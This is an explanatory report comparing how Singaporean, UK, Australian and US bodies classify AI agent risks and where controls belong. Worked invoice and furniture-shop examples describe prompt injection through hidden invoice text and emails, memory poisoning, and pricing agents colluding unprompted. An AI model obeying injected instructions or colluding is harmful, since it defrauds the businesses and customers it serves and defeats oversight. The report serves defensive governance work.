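# Identity, tools, memory and planning: how regulators classify the risks of AI agents

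## What an AI agent is made of and what a control point is

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools, with limited human involvement. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier, but an agent with access to a company's mailbox, accounts and bank can also send the letter, correct the ledger and pay the bill. Since late 2025 governments, regulators and standards bodies have begun to classify the risks of such systems, often by the part of the agent where a fault arises. That is usually also a part where somebody can place a check. Four parts come up repeatedly: the identity under which the agent acts, the tools it can use, the memory it keeps and the plan it follows.

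Officials have not agreed on what counts as an agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its guide for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which starts instead from features that most agents share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) reviewed eleven regulatory and industry texts and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition. It also criticises officials for describing agents in terms of human thought, as things that "reason" and "decide", and proposes that regulators look instead at the loop in which an agent runs. In this loop, ordinary software calls the model, reads the output as a request to run a function, runs that function, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, until some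 condition ends the cycle. The paper is a preprint by two postgraduate researchers, and its criticism of Singapore concerns a 2020 framework, not the 2026 one. But its description of the loop is sound, and it explains why the permissions and software around a model matter as much as the model.

The word "agent" can mislead because it has different meanings in computing and law. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) states that it uses the computing sense. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person, and the agent's acts may bind that person. Calling software an agent does not give it that legal status.

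IMDA counts eight parts in an AI agent. The model interprets and generates text. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory stores information for later use. Planning and reasoning turn a goal into steps, tools let the agent act on other systems, and protocols standardise how it communicates with tools and other agents. Controls are the seventh part and logging and monitoring the eighth, and both exist for safety. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give a similar but shorter list in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Their list counts external data sources as a separate part. Identity is on neither list, although both texts discuss it at length elsewhere. It is more a credential than a component, and it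 lets other systems recognise the agent and trace its actions to an accountable person or organisation.

### One invoice, step by step

Suppose that a clerk forwards a supplier's invoice for £4,800 to an agent and asks it to pay.

The model receives the clerk's message and the text of the invoice. It may misread the amount or produce a supplier's name that appears nowhere in the document. The more serious danger is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in a message, web page or file as an instruction. The invoice might contain a line in white print on a white background, which the clerk doesn't notice, stating that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose hidden prompts lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Security staff can filter incoming documents for such text,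 though the same agencies claim only that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many of the common risks.

Along with the invoice, the model receives standing instructions from the company or its software supplier. These might be to pay only invoices that match a purchase order and to ask a manager about anything above £5,000. The people who write and test these instructions can catch vague or contradictory ones, but they cannot guarantee that the model will follow clear ones.

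The agent then makes a plan. A sensible one would be to open the invoice, find the purchase order, compare the two, look up the supplier's bank details, pay and update the ledger. According to IMDA, a plan can fail because it cannot achieve the task, contradicts what the user wanted, or drifts from an earlier plan. For example, the agent might fail to find the purchase order and carry on without it. The clerk could read and edit the plan before the agent acts. A developer could go further and build the sequence into ordinary software, so that the payment cannot run until the comparison has produced a match.

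Then the agent makes a tool call, a request to outside software to do something. The model outputs structured text naming the payment tool, the account and the amount, and other software turns this into a request to the bank under the agent's credential. An agent can call the wrong tool, call the right one with the wrong input, or call one that does not exist. If the injection has worked, this call names the fraudster's account. More parties can intervene here than at any other step: whoever runs the software that relays the call, the owner of the accounting system, a manager whose approval the system requires, and the bank. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has asked financial firms to consider whether they should accept payments on an agent's instruction at all.

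Many agents connect to tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. An MCP server is a program that offers the agent a set of functions and passes its calls to the underlying system. As an example of the risks, IMDA describes an untrusted server containing code that sends the user's data elsewhere. It suggests that companies let agents contact only servers on an approved list. Because an MCP server sits between the agent and the company's systems, it is also a natural place to filter sensitive data and log what the agent does.

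After the payment, the agent may make a memory write, which stores information for use in a later step or session. It might record the fraudster's account number as the supplier's current one. When a genuine invoice with no hidden text arrives the following month, the agent reads its own note and pays the fraudster again. Whoever runs the memory store could prevent this by refusing to store bank details, so that the agent has to look them up in the supplier register each time.

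Finally, the agent reports the result, and the report can be wrong too. If the bank's reply timed out, the agent may have assumed the first payment failed and sent a second. A clerk who compares the report with the bank statement will notice the second payment, but by then it is too late to refuse it, and the company can only try to get the money back.

The people who could step in have to know that it is their job. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. In a company that pays invoices, these roles could easily belong to five people in three departments.

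### What a control point needs

In this report, a control point is a place in an agent's operation where a person or software can observe an action, enforce a rule by allowing, refusing, changing or undoing the action, and record what happened. The term has no single official definition.

The payment call has all four if the company sets it up properly. The accounting software receives the account and the amount before any money moves. It has a rule that the account must match the supplier register. It can block the request, and it logs the attempt.

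The check is weaker than it looks if any one of these is missing. An instruction that forbids payments to new accounts is a rule without the power to enforce it. A log that somebody reads on Fridays provides observation and a record, but it cannot stop a payment on Tuesday. A manager who receives only the message "Approve payment?" and a button can refuse the payment but sees almost nothing about it. Records can also fail in a less obvious way. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a scenario in which an attacker acts through a trusted agent's identity, so the audit log looks legitimate and delays detection.

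The closest official terms each cover part of this idea. IMDA recommends "checkpoints or action boundaries" where a human must approve the agent's next action. It lists permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments among the irreversible actions that call for a checkpoint. IMDA's concept is narrower because the check is always a person's approval and always comes before the action. But IMDA adds that systems should deny an action by default when the approver cannot be reached, a rule that software has to enforce.

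ASD's ACSC and its partners use the term "human control points" for measures across the whole workflow: live monitoring with the ability to interrupt, mandatory approval of decisions, and auditing and reversal afterwards. Unlike IMDA's checkpoints, these include undoing an action, but they still place a human at every point. For software checks, the agencies recommend "centralised policy decision points for each action" and refer readers to an older American document on network security.

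Zero Trust Architecture (SP 800-207), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from the premise that an organisation should trust no user, device or program merely because it is already inside the network. A policy decision point decides whether a given subject may access a given resource, and a policy enforcement point opens, monitors and eventually closes the connection. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which passes it to the enforcement point. A "subject" can be an application or another non-human entity, so the scheme covers AI agents without being amended.

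Of the three, NIST's version comes closest to a full control point, because it has a request to observe, a policy, an enforcer and a log. NIST uses an airport to explain where the check should be. Passengers go through security once, and everyone near the gates is then trusted, although the checkpoint can't control what happens there. NIST therefore wants the trusted area to be as small as possible and the check as close as possible to whatever it protects. An agent that authenticates in the morning and can then use the whole accounting system is like a passenger who has cleared security. A check directly in front of the payment function would apply again at every payment.

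The fit is not perfect, because NIST's principles call for granting access to a resource one session at a time, whereas the six agencies want a decision for each action. A single session could contain forty payments. NIST also designed its scheme to control who may reach which resource. In the invoice fraud, the agent is genuine, has permission to use the payment system and sends a well-formed request, so the request would pass unless somebody had also written a rule about payees.

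### Limits in software and limits in words

Such a rule about payees is a deterministic control, a limit enforced by ordinary software that holds whatever the model outputs. The alternative is a prompt-layer control, a limit the model receives as an instruction and may fail to follow. IMDA prefers deterministic limits, especially for higher-risk actions. If an agent should not use a tool, the company should block the tool rather than just tell the agent not to use it. IMDA also gives a practical reason: users tend to word their prompts differently, while a limit in the system is the same for everyone. Osmond and Jego go further and describe asking a model to police its own calls as "merely advanced prompt engineering".

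That goes a little too far, because a deterministic control catches only what its author anticipated. A £5,000 cap won't stop a fraudulent invoice for £4,800, and no fixed rule will recognise every suspicious letter from a supplier. IMDA accepts that a model-based check can work best where the risk is hard to put into rules, and gives harmful content as its example. For payments, it is probably sensible to use a model to flag what looks odd and deterministic software to control what can leave the bank account.

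The best known deterministic limit is least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. The NCSC guidance adds that it should have this access only for the shortest time required. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and purchase orders and to request payments to suppliers already on the register. It doesn't need to edit the register, and if it lacked that permission, the hidden line in the invoice could not change the supplier's details there. In IMDA's terms, least privilege shrinks the agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it through its tools and its permissions on them. A company can separately reduce the agent's autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach the goal, by requiring a manager's approval.

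### Three ways to sort the same risk

Classifications of agent risks are hard to compare, partly because they use different criteria. Some sort risks by component, meaning the part of the agent where the fault appears. Others sort them by cause or by the resulting harm. The fraudulent invoice can be classified in all three ways.

It belongs under tools when sorted by component, because IMDA discusses injections there. IMDA's reason is that tools connect the agent to outside systems. If the agent also stores the false account number, a second entry under memory would be reasonable.

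ASD's ACSC and its partners sort risks largely by cause, under five headings: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Prompt injection comes under behaviour. But the fraud succeeded partly because the agent could pay any account, which is a privilege risk. If the system checked the agent's permissions only at start-up, that is also a design and configuration risk.

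IMDA lists harms separately: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. The fraud seems to be an unauthorised action, but a strict reader could call the transfer an erroneous action within the agent's authority, because the agent had permission to make payments of this size.

So one event can plausibly be labelled in at least five ways, and the number of "tool risks" in one document cannot be compared with the number of "privilege risks" in another. The three approaches also serve different readers. An engineer deciding where to put a check needs to know the component, an investigator trying to prevent a repeat needs to know the cause, and a manager or an insurer will start from the harm.

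### Which texts bind anyone

The texts that classify agent risks differ greatly in legal force. The EU AI Act and data protection law are binding, so an authority or a court can enforce the duties they create. Osmond and Jego note that the AI Act does not define agentic AI but covers agents through its general definition of an AI system, with duties for the provider, who develops and supplies a system, and for the deployer, who uses it.

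A supervisory expectation is a regulator's account of what it wants from the firms it oversees under existing rules. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out such expectations and is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Its typical phrasing is "We expect you to demonstrate", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The sanctions come from the existing rules and include financial penalties, bans on individuals and prosecution. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA's head told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that his priority was to make full use of existing powers, including those under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

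Voluntary guidance has official authority but carries no penalty of its own. Most of the detailed work on agents is voluntary guidance. In August 2026, for example, the NCSC gave interim advice urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Industry lists have no public authority. The main example is the list of ten risks for agents that OWASP, a community of software security practitioners, released in December 2025.

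| Text | Kind | What can follow if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; data protection law | Binding law | Enforcement under the law itself |
| FCA statement on agents | Supervisory expectation | Sanctions for breach of the existing rules behind it |
| IMDA framework | Voluntary guidance | No direct penalty |
| Joint guidance of ASD's ACSC and partners | Voluntary guidance | No direct penalty |
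| NCSC interim advice | Voluntary guidance | No direct penalty |
| NIST's work on agents | Voluntary guidance | No direct penalty |
| OWASP list | Industry list | No direct penalty |

The guidance in the lower rows can still gain authority from other texts. ASD's ACSC and its partners, six government agencies in all, tell organisations to use OWASP's list, which practitioners wrote, when they model threats. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FCA expects senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of the AI they are responsible for. A bank that has to prove it did so may well cite the voluntary guidance it followed, and will have more to explain if it followed none.

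## Singapore's frameworks: risks sorted by an agent's parts and capabilities

Singapore has two official frameworks for AI agents, both voluntary. IMDA released the first version of its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. After more than 60 companies sent comments, it released version 1.5 on 20 May and a further update on 5 June. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds digital services for the government, wrote the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework and put it online in 2025. That December, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) set out a full list of risks and controls.

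The two frameworks differ mostly in how detailed they are. IMDA sorts risks by the part of the agent where they arise and gives a short table of sample controls. ARC also sorts them by what the agent can do, and attaches numbered controls to each risk. IMDA refers readers to ARC for a longer list. IMDA's framework is meant for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to the launch statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

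One such organisation might be a furniture shop whose agent answers customers' emails and edits the customer database. The agent can look up an order, change a delivery address and send a reply in the shop's name without an employee reading it first.

### From an agent's parts to five harms

IMDA regards most risks of agents as familiar. An agent is software with a language model inside, so it inherits ordinary software faults, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a text field. It also inherits the faults of language models, which invent facts, show bias, leak data and are vulnerable to prompt injection. IMDA says these faults appear in three new places in agents: planning and reasoning, tools, and protocols such as MCP.

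At the furniture shop, a planning fault could lead the agent to cancel an order the customer wanted to exchange. A tool fault could be as small as using somebody else's order number. A protocol fault, such as a connection to an untrusted MCP server, can occur without any mistake by the model.

IMDA then lists five harms. One is erroneous actions, whose seriousness depends on the task. A wrong date matters more for a medical appointment than for a sofa delivery. Another is unauthorised actions, which fall outside the agent's permitted scope, such as going ahead without an approval that company policy requires. Biased or unfair actions can occur in choosing suppliers, awarding grants and hiring. An agent can also disrupt connected systems, for example by deleting a company's live code or sending another system more requests than it can handle.

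A data breach can happen when an attacker tricks the agent into revealing private information, or when the agent discloses it unprompted because it doesn't recognise the information as sensitive. IMDA also counts the wrongful modification of sensitive data as a breach, because agents can change records as well as read them.

This breadth makes the harms overlap. If a customer writes "please send it to my sister's this time" and the agent overwrites the customer's permanent address, that is both an erroneous action and a data breach, because the agent has wrongly changed personal data. If the shop's policy requires a confirmation email before any change of address, it is an unauthorised action as well. IMDA does not pair particular sources with particular harms or say which label takes precedence. The overlap matters little to a manager checking that the team has considered everything, but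 anyone comparing the number of data breaches at two companies would first have to write a stricter definition.

### What makes a use risky

The shop also needs to know how much to worry about the five harms. IMDA treats risk as a function of impact, meaning how bad the result would be, and likelihood. It lists five factors for each and says the lists are not exhaustive. Access to external systems is on both lists, so there are nine different factors. The last column of the table applies them to the furniture shop.

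| Factor | What it affects | The furniture shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and its tolerance of error | Impact | Moderate: a late sofa is a nuisance |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | High: names, addresses, order histories |
| Access to external systems | Both | High: anyone can email it, and it can email anyone |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Medium: few tools, but it can write to the database |
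| Reversibility | Impact | Mixed: an address is easy to restore, a sent email is not |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Low with a fixed procedure, higher if it uses its own judgement |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Low for address changes, higher for complaints |
| An outside provider | Likelihood | Higher if the shop rents the agent and cannot see how it works |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | Low, because there is only one agent |

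Action-space and autonomy underlie much of this table. An agent's action-space grows as its tools reach beyond an isolated test environment to the company's own systems and then the outside world, and as it gains permission to write as well as read. Its autonomy grows as its instructions get looser and people are less involved. IMDA compares two versions of a software engineering agent to show that action-space and autonomy can vary separately. One has more autonomy but a smaller action-space, since it can search and read any file without asking but cannot change anything or reach outside systems. The other can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure.

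The furniture shop can therefore reduce the damage without supervising every email. If it removes the agent's permission to delete records, the agent can still decide for itself how to answer a complaint. By contrast, a computer-use agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. It needs no specially built tools, so its action-space is roughly whatever a person could do at that computer.

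IMDA gives no scale for the factors and no score above which a company should stop. It does say that not every task suits an agent and that a fixed workflow may work better. Companies have to set their own limits, so two careful companies could assess the same agent and reach different answers. Dayos, one of the firms in the case studies, set its limits by sorting its IT requests into tiers.

To make the assessment more rigorous, IMDA recommends threat modelling, in which a team writes out the steps an attacker might take, and taint tracing, in which the team follows untrusted data through the system. At the shop, taint tracing would reveal a path that the table of factors would not. The text of an incoming email goes to the model, perhaps into a note field in the database, and from there into the agent's next reply, possibly to a different customer.

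### When there are several agents

IMDA's January version had no separate section on systemic and multi-agent risks, which version 1.5 covers more fully. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*, a lawyers' summary of the January version, mentions only briefly that agents working in parallel may compete or coordinate in unintended ways.

Some of the new section also applies to a single agent. An agent acts faster than a supervisor can follow, and an early mistake can grow as later steps build on it. In IMDA's example, a made-up inventory figure leads to orders for far too many or too few goods. With several agents, such mistakes can happen in more places, and because agents often share context and memory, private data can also leak from more places.

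Agent sprawl is uncontrolled growth in the number of agents. The furniture shop's marketing team might set up one agent for newsletters and its warehouse another for deliveries, and a year later nobody knows which agents can still read the customer database. Old and new agents may also fail to communicate properly. The framework addresses sprawl with a central record of every agent's identity and permissions.

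Miscoordination occurs when agents on the same task interpret the user's intent differently and work towards different goals, while conflict occurs when their goals differ from the start. As an example of conflict, IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. Such conflict is not always a fault, since many companies set up departments to check each other in this way, but it becomes one when nobody has decided which agent prevails and a customer is promised a refund and then refused it.

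Collusion is the hardest of the four to control. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents at different companies that watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to collude. Researchers have studied this behaviour in pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models. The sample controls for multi-agent systems are to make agents exchange structured messages instead of free text and to limit the memory they share. These should help with miscoordination, but they would not help in this case because the pricing agents only read public prices and never exchange messages.

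IMDA writes that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems bring different kinds of risk. It also warns that teams cannot predict some group behaviour by testing each agent alone, and that testing is even harder when agents belong to different organisations.

### Why IMDA prefers limits in software

For most of these risks, IMDA prefers limits set in software to instructions given to the model. Its reasons include that prompts vary between users, that an agent may "forget" instructions, and that an attacker may get round them. A company can also test a software limit directly. The shop can try to delete a record through the agent's account and see whether the database blocks the deletion.

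In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may use, which contribution rates and expense limits apply, and the maximum total it may transfer. Every action passes through a secure area of the hardware, which blocks and logs anything beyond those terms. These limits apply whether the agent has misread a figure or followed a malicious instruction. The agent never receives the salaries or bank account numbers, so a deceptive email cannot trick it into revealing them.

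The credential covers only what somebody wrote into it. If the agent paid one employee too much and another too little, the total could stay under the ceiling. The payroll cycle also includes checks on expense claims and account details, which a rule about the total could not replace.

Under IMDA's framework, a company that relies on a weaker limit where fixed rules do not work well should add monitoring or human review. Limits set at the design stage may not cover what happens while the agent is running, so the framework also recommends controls that act during use, such as a cap on the number of tool calls.

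Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company in Singapore, combined both kinds of control. Its agent fills in security questionnaires from a client's past answers and policy documents, and early on it tended to rely on expired versions. The developers labelled the documents with version numbers and expiry dates instead of telling the model to be more careful. Ordinary software, which can compare dates reliably, then passes only the current documents to the model. A second model checks whether each answer follows from the evidence, since that requires interpreting the text. The process stops if the agent fails its checks three times.

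IMDA's table of sample controls is less strict than its general advice. For planning, it lists three controls: prompting the agent to reflect on whether its plan follows the user's instructions, prompting it to summarise what it has understood and ask for clarification, and logging the plan for the user to check. The first two are prompt-layer controls, and the log helps only if the user reads it. Stricter controls are difficult here because no simple rule can check whether a plan matches what somebody meant. But the table could usefully have included IMDA's advice elsewhere to build a required sequence of steps into the workflow.

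A trial by Google and three Singapore agencies shows how difficult the choice can be. They tested computer-use agents on several tasks, including help with applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent entered personal details that the application did not need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to include everything. IMDA concludes that such findings could lead to more specific prompt-layer safeguards. That fits its exception for risks that are hard to define, because whether an illness is relevant depends on the application. But software could have removed some of the details before the agent received them, which would be safer for a bank account number that no form requires.

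### The OpenClaw case study

In May 2026 IMDA applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works as a personal assistant through chat services such as Telegram and Slack. People use it to compile research, answer customers and fix code. IMDA's case study draws on the experience of GovTech, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), Microsoft and the transport company Grab. OpenClaw was released with limited security controls. IMDA's concerns include gaps in authentication and access control, exposure of sensitive data, third-party add-ons, and memory poisoning, in which false or malicious information gets stored in the agent's memory.

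The advice follows the framework's four parts, which cover the initial assessment of risk, human accountability, technical controls and the responsibilities of users. A company should keep OpenClaw away from employees' main computers and from critical systems, including those that handle money or sensitive data. It should set up several agents with narrow roles instead of a single powerful one. The system itself should enforce any requirement for human approval. Developers should tighten the permissive default settings and give the agent its own credentials. Before launch they should test the restrictions by attempting forbidden actions, and afterwards they should log everything the agent does. The company should also train employees in the risks.

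Much of this advice limits the damage an agent can do without making the agent itself more reliable, which is sensible for immature software. The furniture shop would be advised not to install OpenClaw on the owner's laptop and give it the whole customer database. IMDA also advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long, which may limit its usefulness as an autonomous assistant.

IMDA gives memory little attention. It names memory poisoning among its concerns about OpenClaw, but none of the measures it lists deals with memory directly. Version 1.5 has the same gap. Memory is the third of the eight components, but it is missing from the list of places where faults can appear, and the table of sample controls has rows for planning, tools, protocols and multi-agent interactions but none for memory. The closest entry is the advice to limit memory shared between agents, which doesn't help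 an organisation with only one agent. IMDA does recognise the problem elsewhere, noting that lasting memory raises the risk to sensitive data and naming memory poisoning among the common security threats. The table is only illustrative, and ARC, one of the two longer lists it refers to, does cover memory.

### How ARC gets from capabilities to controls

Khoo and colleagues divide a system into components, design and capabilities. The components are the model, tools, instructions and memory. Design covers how agents connect with each other, their roles and access rights, and the monitoring of the whole system. Capabilities are the actions the system can carry out by itself. The thirteen capabilities include planning, choosing tools, searching the internet, running code, making business transactions and managing files and data.

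GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* lists baseline risks for every agent, which come from its components and design. It then adds risks for each capability, so an agent that only searches the web gets a shorter list than one that also runs code. Khoo and colleagues count this among the framework's benefits because it spares lower-risk systems an excessive burden.

GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* gives two reasons against assessing each tool individually. First, many tools do the same thing, such as the various search services, while a single tool may do several things. The MCP server of the code-hosting service GitHub, for example, can both read proposed changes and commit code. Second, rules for individual tools would become outdated quickly. Khoo and colleagues add that people without technical training find actions easier to understand than tools.

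Each risk in the register must have an origin in one of these elements, a way of failing and a resulting hazard. The failure may come from the agent, outside manipulation or a faulty tool. The nine types of hazard include damage to data and networks, hateful content and danger to users. In one of the paper's examples, an agent overwhelms a database with repeated queries. The origin is the capability to manage data, the agent itself fails, and the hazard is to the application and its infrastructure. Not every combination makes sense, so the paper recommends keeping only those supported by research or real cases.

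Each risk comes with controls at three levels. A company must adopt the level 0 controls, which Khoo and colleagues call cardinal, as they stand. It should adopt or adapt those at level 1, and level 2 contains best practices for high-risk systems. The level 0 requirement applies only to organisations that have chosen to use ARC. An earlier web page, GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework*, offered a simpler choice between a short list of baseline controls for all systems and a longer list for critical systems.

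### Counting the risks and controls

LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, an entry in the company's online catalogue, gives totals of 46 risks and 108 controls. The risk total is correct, since the register has 11 component risks, 7 design risks and 28 capability risks.

The second figure, 108, counts a control once for each risk it appears under. Human approval before high-impact actions, for example, appears under five risks. Controls in the register are numbered only from 1 to 88, and numbers 87 and 88 repeat 85 and 86 in almost the same words. About 86 is therefore a better starting estimate of how many measures a company might have to put in place.

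A more serious problem than the total is that, from about the thirteenth risk onwards, many controls seem to be listed one risk too early. In the main text, Khoo and colleagues recommend filtering web content before it enters a prompt as a defence against malicious websites, but the register lists that control under the preceding risk, the leakage of payment credentials. Likewise, the advice to tell recipients that an AI system wrote a message is listed under copyright, although it fits the next risk, that recipients will not know who wrote the message. A developer who followed the register row by row would apply these controls to the wrong risks.

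The worked examples have errors too. The paper applies 48 risks to an imaginary coding agent, although the register contains only 46. For an imaginary research agent, it cites risks 53 and 54, which do not exist. The authors may have written the examples for an earlier, longer register. These errors don't undermine the idea of linking capabilities to controls, but a company should match the capabilities and controls by their content before it relies on the list.

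### One agent from start to finish

The furniture shop's agent has five of the thirteen capabilities. It plans, because it turns a customer's message into steps, and it chooses between its mail and database tools. It communicates in natural language. Its messages to customers count as official communication because it sends them in the shop's name without review, and its work on customer records counts as file and data management.

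The baseline includes 18 risks. Planning adds two, tool use one, official communication two, and file and data management four, for a total of 27. Three of the baseline risks concern several agents working together, so the shop can set those aside, leaving 24.

Natural language communication adds no risks to the shop's list, even though the shop's agent writes emails all day. The register puts invented facts, disclosure of personal information and unqualified advice under multimodal understanding and generation, which the paper defines in terms of images, audio and video. The shop should probably include all six risks under that capability, for a total of 30, even though a strict reading would exclude them. Khoo and colleagues assign these risks to their own research agent, which has no multimodal capability either.

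The next table lists the risks closest to the agent's daily work and matches them with controls by content, not by row. The number after each control is its level.

| Part or capability | Risk | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Official communication | The agent makes a false promise | Human approval on sensitive matters (0); standard templates (0); a way for customers to query a reply (1) |
| Official communication | Customers cannot tell who wrote the reply | A notice that an AI system wrote it (2) |
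| File and data management | The agent overwrites or deletes records | Recoverable versions (0); no write access unless necessary (1); human approval of destructive changes (1) |
| File and data management | The agent overloads the database | Limits on the rate of queries (0); stored results for repeated queries (0); checks on queries before they run (2) |
| File and data management | The agent exposes personal data | Filters that detect such data (1); no access unless strictly required (2) |
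| Memory | False or malicious information enters memory | Limits on what the agent may store (0); filters on each memory write (1); a log of changes (2) |
| Roles and access controls | The agent has too many permissions | The minimum permissions for the task (1); an identity of its own (1) |

Next the shop would score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and again for likelihood. Any risk that scored at least a set threshold, say 3, on both would need controls. The shop might give database overload a 2 for impact, because it receives only a few dozen emails a day, and drop it. A false promise might score 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. If the agent told a customer that the shop would collect a used mattress for free, the shop would have to honour the promise or apologise. Templates would prevent most such promises at little cost.

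Prompt injection is harder to place in the register, which has entries for malicious websites, text on a computer screen, and files or data, but none for the body of an email. Files or data is the closest entry, and the control that fits best is to refuse unknown files until somebody has scanned them. A scan may find malware in an attachment, but it will not catch a sentence in the email asking the agent to send all future deliveries to a new address.

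The framework lists better defences under other risks. Filters that look for injected instructions come under malicious websites, a risk the shop would not select because its agent does not browse the web. Two more defences come under a baseline risk about untrusted text in system instructions. The shop could mark off the customer's message and instruct the model to treat it only as data, or it could use a separate model to extract the fields the agent needs. The first is at level 0, although it is a prompt-layer control that a model may disregard, and the second is at level 2. A database rule that holds every change of address until the customer has confirmed it through the shop's website is stronger than either.

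The shop therefore gets several useful measures it might not have thought of, such as recoverable versions of its records, but it still has to supply one of the most important controls itself.

### Overlapping categories

ARC's categories overlap as well. If the agent obeys the injected email and deletes a customer's record, the team could file the event under untrusted input, malicious data, excessive permissions or unintended deletion. Khoo and colleagues describe the division into failures and hazards as a heuristic, not a rigid taxonomy, and explain that controls may overlap because they address similar failures or limit the same damage.

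That is a good answer for a checklist. A developer who misses a risk under one heading may still find it under another, and withholding a permission from the agent protects the shop under all four. The answer works less well for the levels. The register puts human approval before high-impact actions at level 1, but human confirmation before high-impact or irreversible tool actions at level 0. At the furniture shop, one button would do both, and it is unclear from the register whether the shop must install it.

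The overlap also makes totals unreliable. LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* counts 18 risks and 94 controls in version 1.5, though IMDA itself numbers neither. The difference between that 18 and ARC's 46 depends largely on how finely someone divided the text, so it doesn't show that ARC is more than twice as thorough.

The two frameworks classify some of the same items differently. IMDA's lists planning as a component and puts access controls among the agent's safety components, while ARC lists planning as a capability and puts access controls under system design. A company that uses both will need a short table of equivalents, which neither agency provides.

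### Whether the controls reduce harm

Neither framework offers evidence that its controls, taken together, reduce harm. In a comparison with other frameworks, Khoo and colleagues describe ARC as having "no empirical evaluation yet", and they leave the validation of risks and controls to future work. They say that a real example or an academic study supports each risk, but evidence that agents delete databases doesn't show that a particular control prevents this, or that it does so without making the agent useless.

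LatticeFlow's catalogue has a space for tests of whether a company passes or fails each control, but it defines none for ARC. *ARCvisor* (2025) describes a GovTech tool for working through ARC that deliberately keeps human decisions in the assessment. The tool should make ARC easier to use, but it doesn't show that the recommended measures work.

IMDA's case studies show that companies and public bodies have put controls of this kind into practice. Most of the reported results are about efficiency, such as Cyber Sierra cutting a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes and Dayos saving $121,000 a year in licence costs. These figures don't measure how often the agents made harmful mistakes before and after the controls. Companies also contributed these accounts themselves, and a firm whose agent had caused a disaster would be less likely to volunteer.

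Some of the case studies describe tests. The property company City Developments Limited wanted to know whether its internal agent would reveal information to employees who were not allowed to see it. The consultancy Knovel logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about areas that each account could not see. It then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. The same kind of test would suit the furniture shop, which could write to its agent as one customer and try to obtain another's address. IMDA explains the method but does not give the leakage rate, with or without the controls.

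Industry support is even weaker evidence. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* reports that Resaro, an AI assurance firm, backed the framework at its launch, and that its co-chief executive said it filled "a critical gap in policy guidance". That may be true, and Resaro is well placed to notice what its clients lack, but it is also likely to benefit from guidance that tells companies to test their agents.

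Several controls are easy to verify. If the database blocks deletions from the agent's account, the agent cannot delete records through that account, and the shop can check this in an afternoon. The effect is less certain for measures that depend on a model or on people's attention, such as prompts to reflect on a plan, filters for injected text, training courses and approvals. To test these, somebody would have to run the same agent with and without the measure, attack it in both conditions, and report how many attacks succeeded and how many ordinary tasks failed.

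### What the authors reply

IMDA, like Khoo and colleagues, anticipates some of these criticisms. It calls its framework a living document and invites corrections and new case studies. Within about five months, it had added the section on multi-agent risks and new factors for risk assessment. The next version could fix the missing row for memory with a single paragraph. Khoo and colleagues call their register a draft that needs continual updating. Revision can quickly correct an error in a row, but producing evidence requires running the trials.

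It is reasonable to publish the controls before the evidence is complete because they are voluntary, and a company can leave out any it finds too expensive. Companies are already deploying agents, and waiting several years for good trials would leave them with less help in the meantime. The argument would be much weaker if a regulator or a large customer began to demand the whole list, since firms would then have to pay for measures of unknown value.

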